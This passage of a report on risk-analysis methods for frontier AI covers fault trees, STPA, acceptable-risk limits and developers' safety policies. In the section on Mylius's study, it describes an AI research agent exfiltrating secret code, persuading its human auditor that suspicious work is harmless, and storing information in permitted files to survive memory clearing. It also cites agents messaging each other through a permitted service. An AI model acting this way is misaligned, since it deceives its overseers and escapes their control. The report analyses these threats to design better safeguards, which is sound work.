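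For steps that nobody can score, the developer should report each expert's result beside any pooled figure. In the pooling example, the three estimates give expected frequencies ranging from one attack every five years to one in almost half a million years. The directors could then ask the most worried expert what evidence would change their mind, and whether the company could collect it before release.

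## Checking for accidents in which no part fails

Analysts use fault trees, event trees and FMEA to find ways a part can fail, such as a classifier missing an exchange or a reviewer clearing the wrong account. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues that this approach overlooks many accidents in complex systems, because every part can work as specified while the control of the whole is inadequate. This is probably the most serious objection to these techniques, because it would still apply if the failure rates were more accurate.

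Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the legs touched the ground. The sensors on the legs were so sensitive that they gave a false touchdown signal when the legs unfolded. This was expected behaviour, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements. The software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. The legs, the sensors and the software had all done what their designers specified. (Investigators had to infer this sequence, because the lander sent no data during its descent.)

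### Why studying the parts separately can mislead

Traditional analysts study each part separately and then combine the results. According to Leveson and Thomas, this works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same way in the system as they do alone, and are not subject to feedback loops. The analyst must also be able to examine how the parts interact two at a time. Giving an event a probability also assumes that it happens at random, which Leveson and Thomas say is not true of software or people.

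The invented developer could easily break these conditions. Suppose its monitoring software flags any account that the classifier has blocked five times. Biology students complain about blocked questions, so the safety engineers relax the classifier's threshold, which they are allowed to do. The classifier now misses 2 dangerous exchanges in 10 instead of 1. Fewer accounts reach five blocks, so monitoring also misses 2 users in 10. With these illustrative figures, the chance of a breach rises from 0.001 to 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004. No part has failed, because the classifier still blocks everything above its threshold and the software still flags every account with five blocks.

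Leveson's objection applies more to how people use fault trees than to the diagram itself. An analyst could add "engineers relax the classifier" to the tree as a basic event. But an analyst asking how the classifier might fail is unlikely to think of a decision that the engineers were entitled to make.

### The four steps of STPA

Leveson's alternative is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), in which the analyst looks for unsafe control and missing feedback. The invented developer could use it to examine how its release committee approves a model.

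The analyst first lists the losses that the people affected want to prevent, such as deaths in a biological attack. The analyst then lists the hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions outside the system, whereas Kaplan and Garrick used the word for a source of danger. One hazard for the developer is "the service gives users complete answers to dangerous biological requests". Reversing it gives the constraint that the service must not give such answers. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to keep to about seven to ten hazards and not to name individual components in them, because doing so this early makes other causes easy to overlook.

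The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. At the developer, the directors set the rules for the release committee, the committee approves or withdraws versions of the model, and the safety engineers adjust the safeguards. Control actions go down the diagram, and feedback such as test results and complaints goes up.

Each controller also has a "process model", its picture of the thing it controls. For software, this is the stored information it acts on. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) describes how a false signal in the Mars accident led to a wrong process model, which led to an unsafe command.

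Just drawing the diagram can expose problems. It might show that somebody has to make a decision without the necessary information, or receives a warning but has no power to act on it. In the invented developer's diagram, no arrow runs from the safety engineers to the committee to report a change in the classifier's threshold.

In the third step, the analyst asks how each control action could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas list four possible ways, and they say the list is provably complete. An analyst can still miss a particular case within one of the four.

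| How a control action can be unsafe | Example from the release decision |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The committee does not approve a repaired classifier while attackers are using a disguise that gets past the current one |
| Somebody takes it in the wrong conditions | The committee approves the model on outdated test results, after the safety engineers have relaxed the classifier |
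| Somebody takes it too early, too late or out of order | The committee approves the model before the review team has enough staff for the new accounts |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The committee leaves its approval in force after attackers have published a disguise that works on all three safeguards |

The FMEA check that compares version numbers would not catch the outdated results, because the engineers changed the classifier and not the model.

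Each entry has to state the conditions that make the action unsafe, since approving a model is not dangerous in itself. These must be the actual conditions, not what the committee believed them to be. The analyst also lists an unsafe action even if a safeguard would probably limit the damage, because STPA is a worst-case method.

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why somebody might take the unsafe action. The committee might approve the model because the test report gives the model's version but not the classifier's settings. The safety engineers have no duty to report the change, and a rival's imminent release discourages anyone from asking for new tests. The analyst also considers how a correct decision could fail to take effect, for example if the committee withdraws a model but a business partner keeps running it.

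These scenarios lead to specific remedies. For example, the developer could adopt a rule that any change to a safeguard voids the existing test results, so the committee could not approve the model until someone repeated the tests.

Writing scenarios is the least structured part of the procedure. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal method, partly because new practitioners may get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

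### STPA applied to AI

Several researchers proposed using STPA on AI before anyone tried it on a frontier developer's safeguards. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, credits Dobbe (2022) with arguing for its use in AI safety. Khlaaf (2023) proposed it for studying behaviour that emerges when the parts of an AI system interact. Both proposals shift attention from the model to the system around it. A developer that only tests what its model can do would not learn whether its committee receives the results in time.

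In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) turned the idea into guidelines called PHASE. They kept STPA's four steps but interpreted them for machine-learning systems, which cause many harms other than the deaths, injuries and property damage that safety engineers usually try to prevent.

In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), Qi, Dong and colleagues surveyed earlier attempts to use STPA on systems with learned components and thought it unclear how effective or general the adapted methods were. Their own version, DeepSTPA, adds the development process to the control structure, starting with the data. It also covers what individual layers of the neural network do. They demonstrated it on a car's automatic emergency braking system, whose network does a much narrower job than a frontier model.

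Touzet and colleagues briefly apply STPA to their release process, which uses an automated policy engine. The unsafe control action is that the engine authorises a disguised request for a biological laboratory protocol, and a human override comes too late. The entry is valid, but an FMEA worksheet with a row for the classifier would include most of it. STPA adds little if the analyst uses it only to describe a safeguard that misses an attack.

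### Mylius's study of a research agent

Mylius's study is much more detailed. He started from a 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) for an AI agent that runs experiments inside the company that developed it. The agent has access to secret code, and the danger is that it sends the code to someone outside the company. The company does not know whether it can trust the agent, so it relies on other AI models that check the agent's work, a human auditor, and a team that can shut everything down.

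Mylius listed six losses and 18 hazards, and followed one hazard through to the end: the agent transmits sensitive data to outsiders. He selected four unsafe control actions and wrote a loss scenario for each:

- The responsible team detects an attempt to send data out but delays the shutdown because of pressure to finish important research. The security staff have no authority to overrule the research managers.
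- A software bug prevents a command from fully clearing the agent's memory, and nobody checks that it worked.
- The agent persuades the auditor that suspicious work is harmless, and no second person reviews the decision.
- The agent stores information in files it has permission to change, and so keeps it after its memory is cleared.

The scenarios about the delayed shutdown and the permitted files support Leveson's critique best. In the first, the alarm works, but the company's priorities prevent a response. In the second, the agent has permission to make every file change it makes. But the memory bug is an ordinary failure that an analyst could find with FMEA. An FMEA might also have included the auditor's mistake, though perhaps not the communication channel that lets the agent influence the auditor.

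Both stronger scenarios resemble the 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which on-call staff let a suspicious run continue and agents exchanged messages through a service they had permission to use. The resemblance is only partial, because there is no evidence that competitive pressure caused the staff's decision. Still, Mylius had described both weaknesses the year before, which suggests they were foreseeable.

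The study could not show that STPA works better than another systematic method, and Mylius does not claim that it does. He compared his results with a sketch that was not meant to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it is weak evidence. A better test would have been to give a second analyst the same amount of time to draw a fault tree. Mylius also left out pre-deployment testing and worked from a published description of a hypothetical system. He recommends a trial on a real system, with one or two people tracking both the cost and the number of new scenarios.

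Two of his four unsafe control actions do not quite fit the handbook's definition. The command to clear the agent's memory is correct but has no effect, so it belongs in the last step, with instructions that are not carried out. The auditor's wrong verdict is faulty feedback rather than a control action. These misclassifications do little harm, because the analysis still identifies the causes, but they suggest that the categories take practice to apply.

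### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson and Thomas write in their STPA handbook that in all the evaluations comparing STPA with methods such as FMEA, fault trees and event trees, analysts using STPA found every scenario that the other methods produced and many more, at much lower cost. They give no counts to support this, and refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops on the method. They also have an interest in the result, since Leveson developed STPA and Thomas teaches it.

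In one of the better-known comparisons, the Japanese space agency, JAXA, tried STPA on an unmanned spacecraft. Kim's *STPA to Subsea* summarises the account that Ishimatsu and others published in 2014. The analysts found everything that was in the existing fault tree, as well as design flaws, software errors and hazardous interactions that were not. Leveson and Thomas co-wrote the 2014 account too.

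*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a broader evaluation sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). About 20 experts from the FAA, NASA and other aviation bodies learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already been through standard safety assessments. The organisers then revealed problems that had emerged when the systems were in use, which neither the experts nor the original teams had known about. The experts reported finding real flaws that the original teams had overlooked.

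Withholding the known problems makes this a more convincing test than a retrospective analysis of a famous accident. But the experts were taking a second look at each system, and a fresh team using fault trees might also have found something new. The main findings are participants' judgements from surveys and discussions, with no count of the flaws each method caught or missed. Thomas, an author of the evaluation, also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

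Analysts using STPA therefore seem likely to find causes that others miss, but nobody should put a number on the advantage. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, at least considers the method worth explaining to practitioners, and published a guide to it, *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)*, in 2024.

### Arguments against relying on STPA

An STPA gives no probabilities. Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios without estimates cannot support real decisions about trade-offs, and the release example illustrates the problem. The analyst can rank unsafe actions by the losses they could lead to, but all four in the table could lead to the same attack, so the developer would still not know whether to hire reviewers or change the rules on test results first.

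Mylius replies that expert judgement without numbers may be the most appropriate method when data are sparse and the harm could be severe. Leveson and Thomas illustrate how wrong a number can be with the example of an aircraft battery. Its manufacturer calculated that cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The example is a good reason to question the assumptions behind such a figure, but it does not help a manager with a limited budget choose between two repairs.

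STPA can also be a lot of work. The control actions in Mylius's study are numbered up to at least 24, so an analyst who checks each one for all four kinds of unsafe action has at least 96 questions to answer before writing any scenarios. Mylius also cites a more encouraging pilot at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose repair would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But that judgement was made in hindsight, it concerned the reliability of Google's services, and Thomas co-wrote the account.

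Thomas and Van Houdt say an STPA team typically needs an experienced facilitator, and that learning the role usually takes years of work on large projects. *Quality Control for RealWorld STPA* (2026) describes an audit of a government-funded project that had applied STPA to an important information system for several years. The project was not producing the expected results, even though its engineers were talented and experienced. The auditors checked it against a recent standard, SAE J3307, which sets out the steps of an STPA and what each should produce. An AI developer could use the same standard to check its own analysis, but few of its staff are likely to have the experience to lead an STPA.

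It is also unclear whether analysts using STPA find more causes or just different ones. Comparing totals is a poor way to tell, because one FMEA row may correspond to several loss scenarios, and an analyst can lengthen either list by splitting entries.

STPA can miss hazards too. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure does not usually show purely physical relationships, such as a fire spreading between neighbouring parts. The equivalent for an AI developer might be a weakness that a model and its classifier share. The diagram would have no arrow for this weakness, because neither component controls the other or sends it feedback. An analyst drawing a fault tree has to ask whether the two share a weakness before multiplying their failure rates.

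Finally, the analyst must be able to draw the control structure. This is feasible for a company, where people have titles and duties, but much harder for competition between companies, where no one is in charge. If a developer publishes its model's weights, it cannot withdraw them and gets little feedback on how people use them. A frontier model also has no known internal control structure. Even in a company, an agent may create a channel that nobody has drawn. Mylius included unauthorised channels among his hazards, so the analyst knows to look for them but not where they are.

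### Running STPA beside a fault tree

An analyst who uses both methods can check each loss scenario against the fault tree. The scenario may describe an event missing from the tree, or a decision that changes several probabilities at once. Relaxing the classifier is such a decision, because it doubles the failure rates of two safeguards that the tree treats as independent.

The developer can then use the tree to estimate how much the scenario raises the risk. Suppose the developer's records show that the classifier ran with a relaxed threshold on one day in five. The average chance of a breach is then 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.004 = 0.0016 per attempt, which is 60% higher than the original estimate. The developer can compare that increase with the cost of repeating the tests after every change. There may be no usable estimate for a scenario such as commercial pressure on the committee, and the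 sensible response is to set a rule about who can overrule whom.

The fault tree can also reduce the work of an STPA. In the invented tree, the classifier's errors and the reviewers' mistakes matter most, so the analyst could first ask the four questions about the decisions of the people who set the classifier's threshold and the size of the review team.

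## Reviewing the analysis and deciding on it

The hypothetical developer's directors now have an FMEA worksheet, two trees, a bow-tie, a set of expert estimates and a list of unsafe decisions. They must decide whether to release the model, although most of them took no part in the analysis and could not repeat it. Decision-makers in nuclear power and spaceflight have faced the same problem, and in two well-documented cases they handled it badly.

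### The Reactor Safety Study

In the 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer, to estimate the chance and consequences of a major reactor accident. According to the American Nuclear Society, an official named Hanauer was persuaded by the plan but wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The study came out in 1975. Two years later the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over reactor safety, appointed seven experts with differing views on nuclear power to review it.

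*Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) concluded that the fault-tree and event-tree method was sound and that the NRC should use it more, but that the study's error bounds were, in general, "greatly understated". Many of the inputs lacked adequate data, the analysts could not quantify common-cause failures, and some of the statistical methods were wrong.

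The reviewers could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. The study did not account for operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which made reactors look more dangerous than they were. Its weak treatment of common causes probably made them look safer. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed with the host that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

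Others thought the review was too harsh or too cautious. *WASH-1400* (1981), a journal article that compared the study with operating experience, cites a report in which the Electric Power Research Institute said the error bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily *greatly*. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, Science Applications, Inc. estimated that the study's average was probably 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. The estimate for the error bars supports Lewis's main complaint, but his group thought nobody could judge whether the average was too high.

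One member of the group, von Hippel, was more sceptical than the rest. He doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to be highly confident that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit that operating experience had already set.

Lewis and colleagues also found it very difficult to follow any of the study's calculations from start to finish, so outsiders could not check the study properly. According to an NRC summary of their review, the study's staff evaded or did not acknowledge some cogent criticisms. Most policymakers read only the study's executive summary, which did not convey the full consequences of an accident or the uncertainty of the probabilities. People then misused the executive summary in arguments about whether reactors were safe enough.

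In a response quoted by WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, the NRC disavowed the executive summary and stopped regarding the overall risk figure as reliable. When the NRC drafted a successor study in 1989, it asked for a peer review because the study's quality and credibility were critical to its policy on severe accidents.

The study's ranking of accidents held up better than its total. The study had found that small coolant leaks, operating upsets and human errors contributed substantially to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this. About six months later, at Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, operators misread the situation and part of the core melted. Touzet and colleagues say the accident validated the probabilistic approach, because analysts who tested a plant only against fixed scenarios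 had struggled to predict that kind of combination. The accident is weaker evidence for the study's numbers, because it is hard to judge an estimated frequency from one event.

### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that estimates of the chance of losing the vehicle and crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

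NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times before retiring it in 2011 and lost two crews. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the managers' estimate had been right, and about 39% if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight had been right.

Engineers disagreed with each other as well as with managers, so it would be too simple to conclude that the engineers were right and the managers wrong. For the main engines alone, an independent consultant put the chance of failure at 1 or 2 in 100, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, at 1 in 10,000, and NASA management at 1 in 100,000. The manufacturer's engineers therefore put the chance of failure more than 30 times lower than NASA's engineers did.

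Some of these figures could be checked against evidence. NASA's range safety officer counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature rocket, and that with special care the rate might fall below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no people. For a crewed vehicle, they wrote, the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or ought to be.

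He also found that NASA's rules for accepting hardware had become less strict. The original rule for the engines required two samples to run without failure for twice the time NASA wanted to certify. After finding cracks in some turbine blades at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, with no margin. Some then argued that a crack didn't count as a failure unless the blade broke.

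The rubber seals in the booster rockets had a similar history. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded one seal to a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in an experiment, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had not intended the seals to erode at all, so the erosion was a warning. An AI developer would make the same mistake if an unknown disguise got past its classifier, nobody was harmed, and its directors took this as proof that the other safeguards were strong enough.

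### Six checks for a reviewer

The two cases suggest six checks that a reviewer could make before anyone acts on an analysis.

| Check | Question for the analysts | At the invented developer |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | What did you leave out, and why do you think it adds little? | Stolen copies of the model; bad safety advice to honest laboratories |
| Dependence | Which probabilities did you multiply, and how do you know the failures are independent? | Results of the same attacks on all three safeguards |
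| Sources of numbers | Is each figure a measurement, a record or an opinion? | The classifier's miss rate is a measurement; the share of users who would act on an answer is an opinion |
| Sensitivity | Which inputs could change the decision? | The chance that a breach leads to an attack |
| Independence of the reviewer | Does the reviewer gain from a release, and can they trace every calculation? | The firm that rents out the classifier should not review it |
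| Expiry | What would make the analysis invalid? | A new model version, a changed threshold or a published disguise |

Lewis and colleagues considered it impossible to list every accident sequence, so they sensibly asked analysts to show, with reasonable assurance, that the omitted sequences contributed little to the risk. The Reactor Safety Study had dismissed fires and earthquakes as negligible, but the reviewers were not convinced. A fire or an earthquake can damage several safety systems at once, so leaving either out is hard to justify.

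A reviewer usually has to choose which dependencies between inputs to check. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten inputs has 45. Most current AI risk models assume that all the pairs are independent. It seems best to start with the pairs that most affect the total and ask for evidence on each.

Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs to see how much the result changes. With the invented developer's earlier figures (100 attempts a year, a fifth of each safeguard's failures sharing a common cause, and 1 breach in 1,000 leading to an attack), an attack happens about once every 490 years. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time. The first two ranges are made up, and the third comes from the three experts.

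| Input | Range | One attack every |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 30 to 300 | 1,630 to 160 years |
| Share of failures with a common cause | 1% to 50% | 5,080 to 200 years |
| Chance that a breach leads to an attack | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 | 490,000 to 5 years |

If the directors will accept no more than one attack per century, only the third input can push the risk past that limit by itself, so more tests of the classifier would do little to settle the question. But the first two inputs can do so together, because 300 attempts a year and a 50% common cause would produce an attack every 66 years. A reviewer should therefore also test combinations of bad values.

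### What counts as acceptable

A risk estimate can't settle a decision until somebody has chosen a limit to compare it with. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Ziosi and colleagues give this figure and the British nuclear limits. Rogero, MIRI's reliability engineer, gives the other two figures in the table and describes the oil and gas one as very rough.

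| Field | Limit | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | 1 in a billion | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing, per flight hour |
| UK nuclear power | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | Risk of death, per plant-year |
| US oil and gas | About 1 in 10,000 | A single death from one source of risk, per year |
| NASA crewed flight | 1 in 270 | Death of the crew, per mission |

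For a fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the aviation limit allows about a 9% chance of one such failure over the fleet's life. If a nuclear risk falls between the two nuclear limits, the operator has to reduce it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

The limits vary partly because people accept different risks for different reasons. Astronauts know the danger and volunteer for it, whereas people living near a refinery do not. Rogero adds that companies treat a 1-in-10,000 chance of a death on site very differently from the same chance of poisoning nearby cities. Most of the people a misused AI model could harm are in the same position as the refinery's neighbours, so NASA's limit would be a poor precedent for AI.

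The choice of unit can matter as much as the number. The invented model would cause about two injuries a year on average. In a country of 60 million people, each person's chance of injury would be about 1 in 29 million a year, which looks trivial. But the chance of an attack somewhere in the country would be about 1 in 490 a year, and one attack in ten would injure 10,000 people. A company that could choose its unit after seeing the result could probably find one that made the model look safe.

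Setting a limit for each hazard also does not set a limit on the total risk. If ten hazards each just meet a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance that at least one causes harm in a given year is about 1 in 100. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers mostly judge risks one by one in their safety policies, and often omit criteria for the combined risk or only imply them.

### Fixed requirements alongside probabilities

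Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours (about 114,000 years), so engineers have to calculate such a small probability. The calculation could easily be wrong if it leaves out a common cause, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone. Aviation regulators also require the manufacturer to show that an aircraft can still climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is.

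Touzet and colleagues compare five industries and conclude that all of them combine probabilities with fixed, or "deterministic", requirements.

| Industry | Use of probabilities | Fixed element |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Estimates for thousands of accident sequences | The plant must withstand a set list of severe accidents, such as a major pipe break |
| Aviation | Hazards graded by severity and probability | The aircraft must survive an engine failure at take-off |
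| Finance | Estimates of how large losses could be | Banks must pass tests against a set crisis, such as a severe recession |
| Cybersecurity | Simulated losses in money | Severity scores for known software weaknesses |
| US Navy submarines | Only for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries | The builder must prove that the hull stays watertight |

The submarine programme is the strictest. Its officials accept only evidence verifiable by observation, measurement or test, so they do not certify a submarine on the basis of probabilities, which nobody can verify. Cybersecurity fits the pattern less well, because a severity score describes how bad a weakness is but does not determine whether anything passes or fails. "All five" therefore seems too strong.

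The NRC, the regulator that first used the method on a large scale, says it still combines quantitative probabilities with qualitative engineering judgement.

From this comparison, Touzet and colleagues argue that AI developers should also meet fixed requirements, and that some outcomes are so severe that their probability must be zero. The other industries do not achieve zero. Passing a pipe-break test shows that a reactor would survive that accident under the stated assumptions, but the reactor could still fail in some other way. Touzet and colleagues accept that developers could not give even this limited assurance for current AI models, because nobody can list the models' credible accidents in advance. They want more research on AI that can be mathematically proven safe.

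A developer can set fixed requirements for the system around the model before that research is done. The invented developer could require that no single failure gives a user a complete dangerous answer. Its exempt laboratory accounts would break this rule, and the directors could see that without a probability. The developer could also require the service to stop whenever the classifier is offline, and an inspector could check both rules.

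### Possible comparisons for an AI developer

Few official limits exist for AI. California's SB 53, as Jackson and colleagues summarise it, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This definition sets a severity threshold but no numerical probability, only the word "plausibly".

Touzet and colleagues describe a system in which society decides in advance how much risk it will tolerate, developers estimate the harm from each model, independent experts audit the estimates, and a regulator compares them with the limit before allowing a release. Similarly, in aviation the regulator, not the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Touzet and colleagues leave the limit to policymakers, which is reasonable in principle but means that developers today have no limit to compare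 their estimates with.

Many developers instead look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to some baseline. This is clearly useful for misuse, because a model that tells a terrorist only what any library would tell them adds little danger. But there is no settled baseline. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies have used human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models.

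A moving baseline can hide a steady rise in risk. Suppose every developer allows itself 20% more risk than the best model already on the market poses. After eight rounds of releases, the risk would be 4.3 times its original level, though no company took a step it considered large. A baseline fixed at a particular date, such as the year before the first of these models came out, would make the rise visible.

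The directors can also use the analysis to compare two versions of their own system. If hiring reviewers would halve the number of breaches and a new classifier would cut it by a tenth, hiring reviewers would prevent more attacks whether 1 breach in 1,000 leads to an attack or 1 in 10. The directors cannot tell from this comparison whether the better version is safe enough to release.

### What developers publish

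METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies that twelve AI companies had published by December 2025 on how they test for and manage severe risks. Nine of the twelve use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without stronger protection. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before the company releases such a model.

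All twelve policies describe safeguards for released models. Nine include conditions for halting a release, eight include conditions for halting development, and seven commit the company to tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities. None of the nine common elements METR lists is a fault tree, a bow-tie or an estimate of the probability of harm. A company may still have produced one, internally or in some other document.

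Companies are still changing their policies. Anthropic, for example, rewrote its in February 2026 around safety roadmaps and risk reports, so METR's comparison no longer describes every company's current rules.

Capability thresholds have some practical merit because a company can test a model's knowledge of biology before release without guessing how many terrorists there are. But the same capability can go with very different risks. The invented model would be on the same side of any biology threshold whether its safeguards shared 1% of their failures or 20%, though it would have about one breach every five years at 1% and about two a year at 20%. A company can use a threshold to decide when it needs strong safeguards, but not to judge whether the ones it has are strong enough.

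xAI and Magic rely more heavily than most companies on numerical test scores, but those scores still measure capability. Google DeepMind comes closer to defining a threshold by risk. Its first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Applying that literally would require estimating the expected harm, perhaps with an event tree.

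The European Code of Practice allows risk tiers based on capabilities and lets companies add risk estimates to them. It also requires a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model and attackers getting around safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave this margin out. A threshold without a margin has the same weakness as the turbine-blade limit that NASA set at exactly the point where it had seen a crack.

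Companies in mature industries routinely tell decision-makers how large a risk is before any action and how much remains afterwards, which engineers call the residual risk. Rogero wrote that he knew of no major AI laboratory that had published anything like a concrete estimate of its residual risk. He is a committed critic who thinks AI is very likely to cause human extinction, and he concedes that most companies in any industry keep such estimates private. Still, a company that says its policy reduces risk to an acceptable level must have some idea of that level, and outsiders cannot assess the claim without knowing it.

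Several developers and researchers are also working on safety cases, like the one for a research agent that Mylius examined. Jackson and colleagues think safety cases complement risk models but cannot replace them, because the writer of a safety case does not try to cover every risk or estimate how large each one is. A fault tree could supply evidence for one step of a safety case's argument, such as the claim that the safeguards rarely fail together.

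### The workshop on validation and institutions

Flood modellers can compare their predictions with flood records, but there is no such record of AI catastrophes, and AI risk models are meant to help prevent the events that would create one. The 22 experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe did not resolve this problem, but they suggested several partial tests.

One way to test a risk model is to check whether it is stable. If the experts' estimates change somewhat but the order of the most important inputs stays the same, the structure is at least coherent. This test can expose a bad model, but a model that passes can still be wrong. Another way is to check a single link by experiment. For example, researchers could give novice hackers access to an AI model, measure how much better they do at a set task, and compare the result with the figure in the risk model. Such experiments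 seem more valuable than stability checks because they add new evidence, though they could not cover the later steps of a biological attack.

Participants also wanted several models of the same risk, built on different assumptions, as in climate science. Two models might produce very different figures for yearly damage and still point to the same safeguard as the first to improve. That match is less reassuring if both models relied on the same experts or test results, so a reviewer should check where each model's inputs came from.

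To follow the workshop's advice on updating, analysts should record the assumption behind each input, the evidence for it and their confidence in it, then revise the analysis when something undermines an assumption, such as the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or a fresh test result. A fixed yearly review could come months too late in a busy period and waste effort in a quiet one. The experts did not agree on how often updates would be needed, and they doubted that the small group of people who do this work could keep up.

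They thought many current risk models are best read as lower bounds on risk, because each covers only a few of the possible scenarios. A lower bound may be good enough for choosing between safeguards. But a regulator needs a cautious upper estimate to set a limit or show that an AI model is safe, and a risk model built to compare safeguards may be unsuitable for that.

Some participants wanted developers to build at least the basic version of the risk models, since developers have the test results and usage data. They wanted outside evaluators to validate and challenge that version using their own information. The same organisation should not advise a developer and later audit it. The Shuttle engine estimates illustrate why this matters, although Rocketdyne's engineers may have been sincere.

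Outside reviewers need access to the details, but a full account of how an attack could succeed would help attackers too. The participants favoured disclosure in tiers, with general findings for the public and detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. They thought a model's structure was often more useful to share than its exact figures, which tend to be more sensitive and apply to fewer systems. They suggested legal protection for people who disclose a danger in good faith before anyone has fixed it.

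For wider oversight, they discussed a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which could bring together the results of independent models. They worried that AI companies would have strong reasons to press such a body for conservative statements, as governments have pressed the panel. A more modest precedent is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which receives reports that companies hesitate to give directly to regulators. All of this is expert opinion, and nobody has tried most of it on AI. But reporting incidents to a neutral body has a long record in aviation and would supply some of the data that the risk models lack.

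### Whether the numbers do more harm than good

Some critics prefer no number to a bad one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that quantitative scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare unrelated risks. For example, careful analysts produced the numbers in the Reactor Safety Study, but readers of the summary still took them as more certain than they were. An AI company has a commercial interest in a low figure, and a regulator without staff to check it might accept it.

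Defenders of numerical estimates can point to the Shuttle. NASA's officials argued that crewed programmes relied on "engineering judgment" instead of numerical probabilities. If everyone had kept to phrases such as "very safe", managers and engineers might have used the same words while their estimates of the risk differed a thousandfold. Because the managers had given a figure, Feynman could challenge it by comparing it with the record of 2,900 rocket flights. Directors who approve a release also make a judgement about probability, even if nobody writes it down, but outsiders can check it only if it is stated.

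The second argument seems stronger, provided the number is always reported with its range. Where data were poor, Lewis and colleagues recommended using the trees to map the accident sequences, stating the limits of knowledge, and giving at most an upper or lower bound. The invented developer could follow this advice by putting the full range from its sensitivity analysis on the first page of its report. The directors could not honestly approve a release based on such a wide range, but they could still adopt the two fixed rules and fund research on how often a breach leads to an attack.
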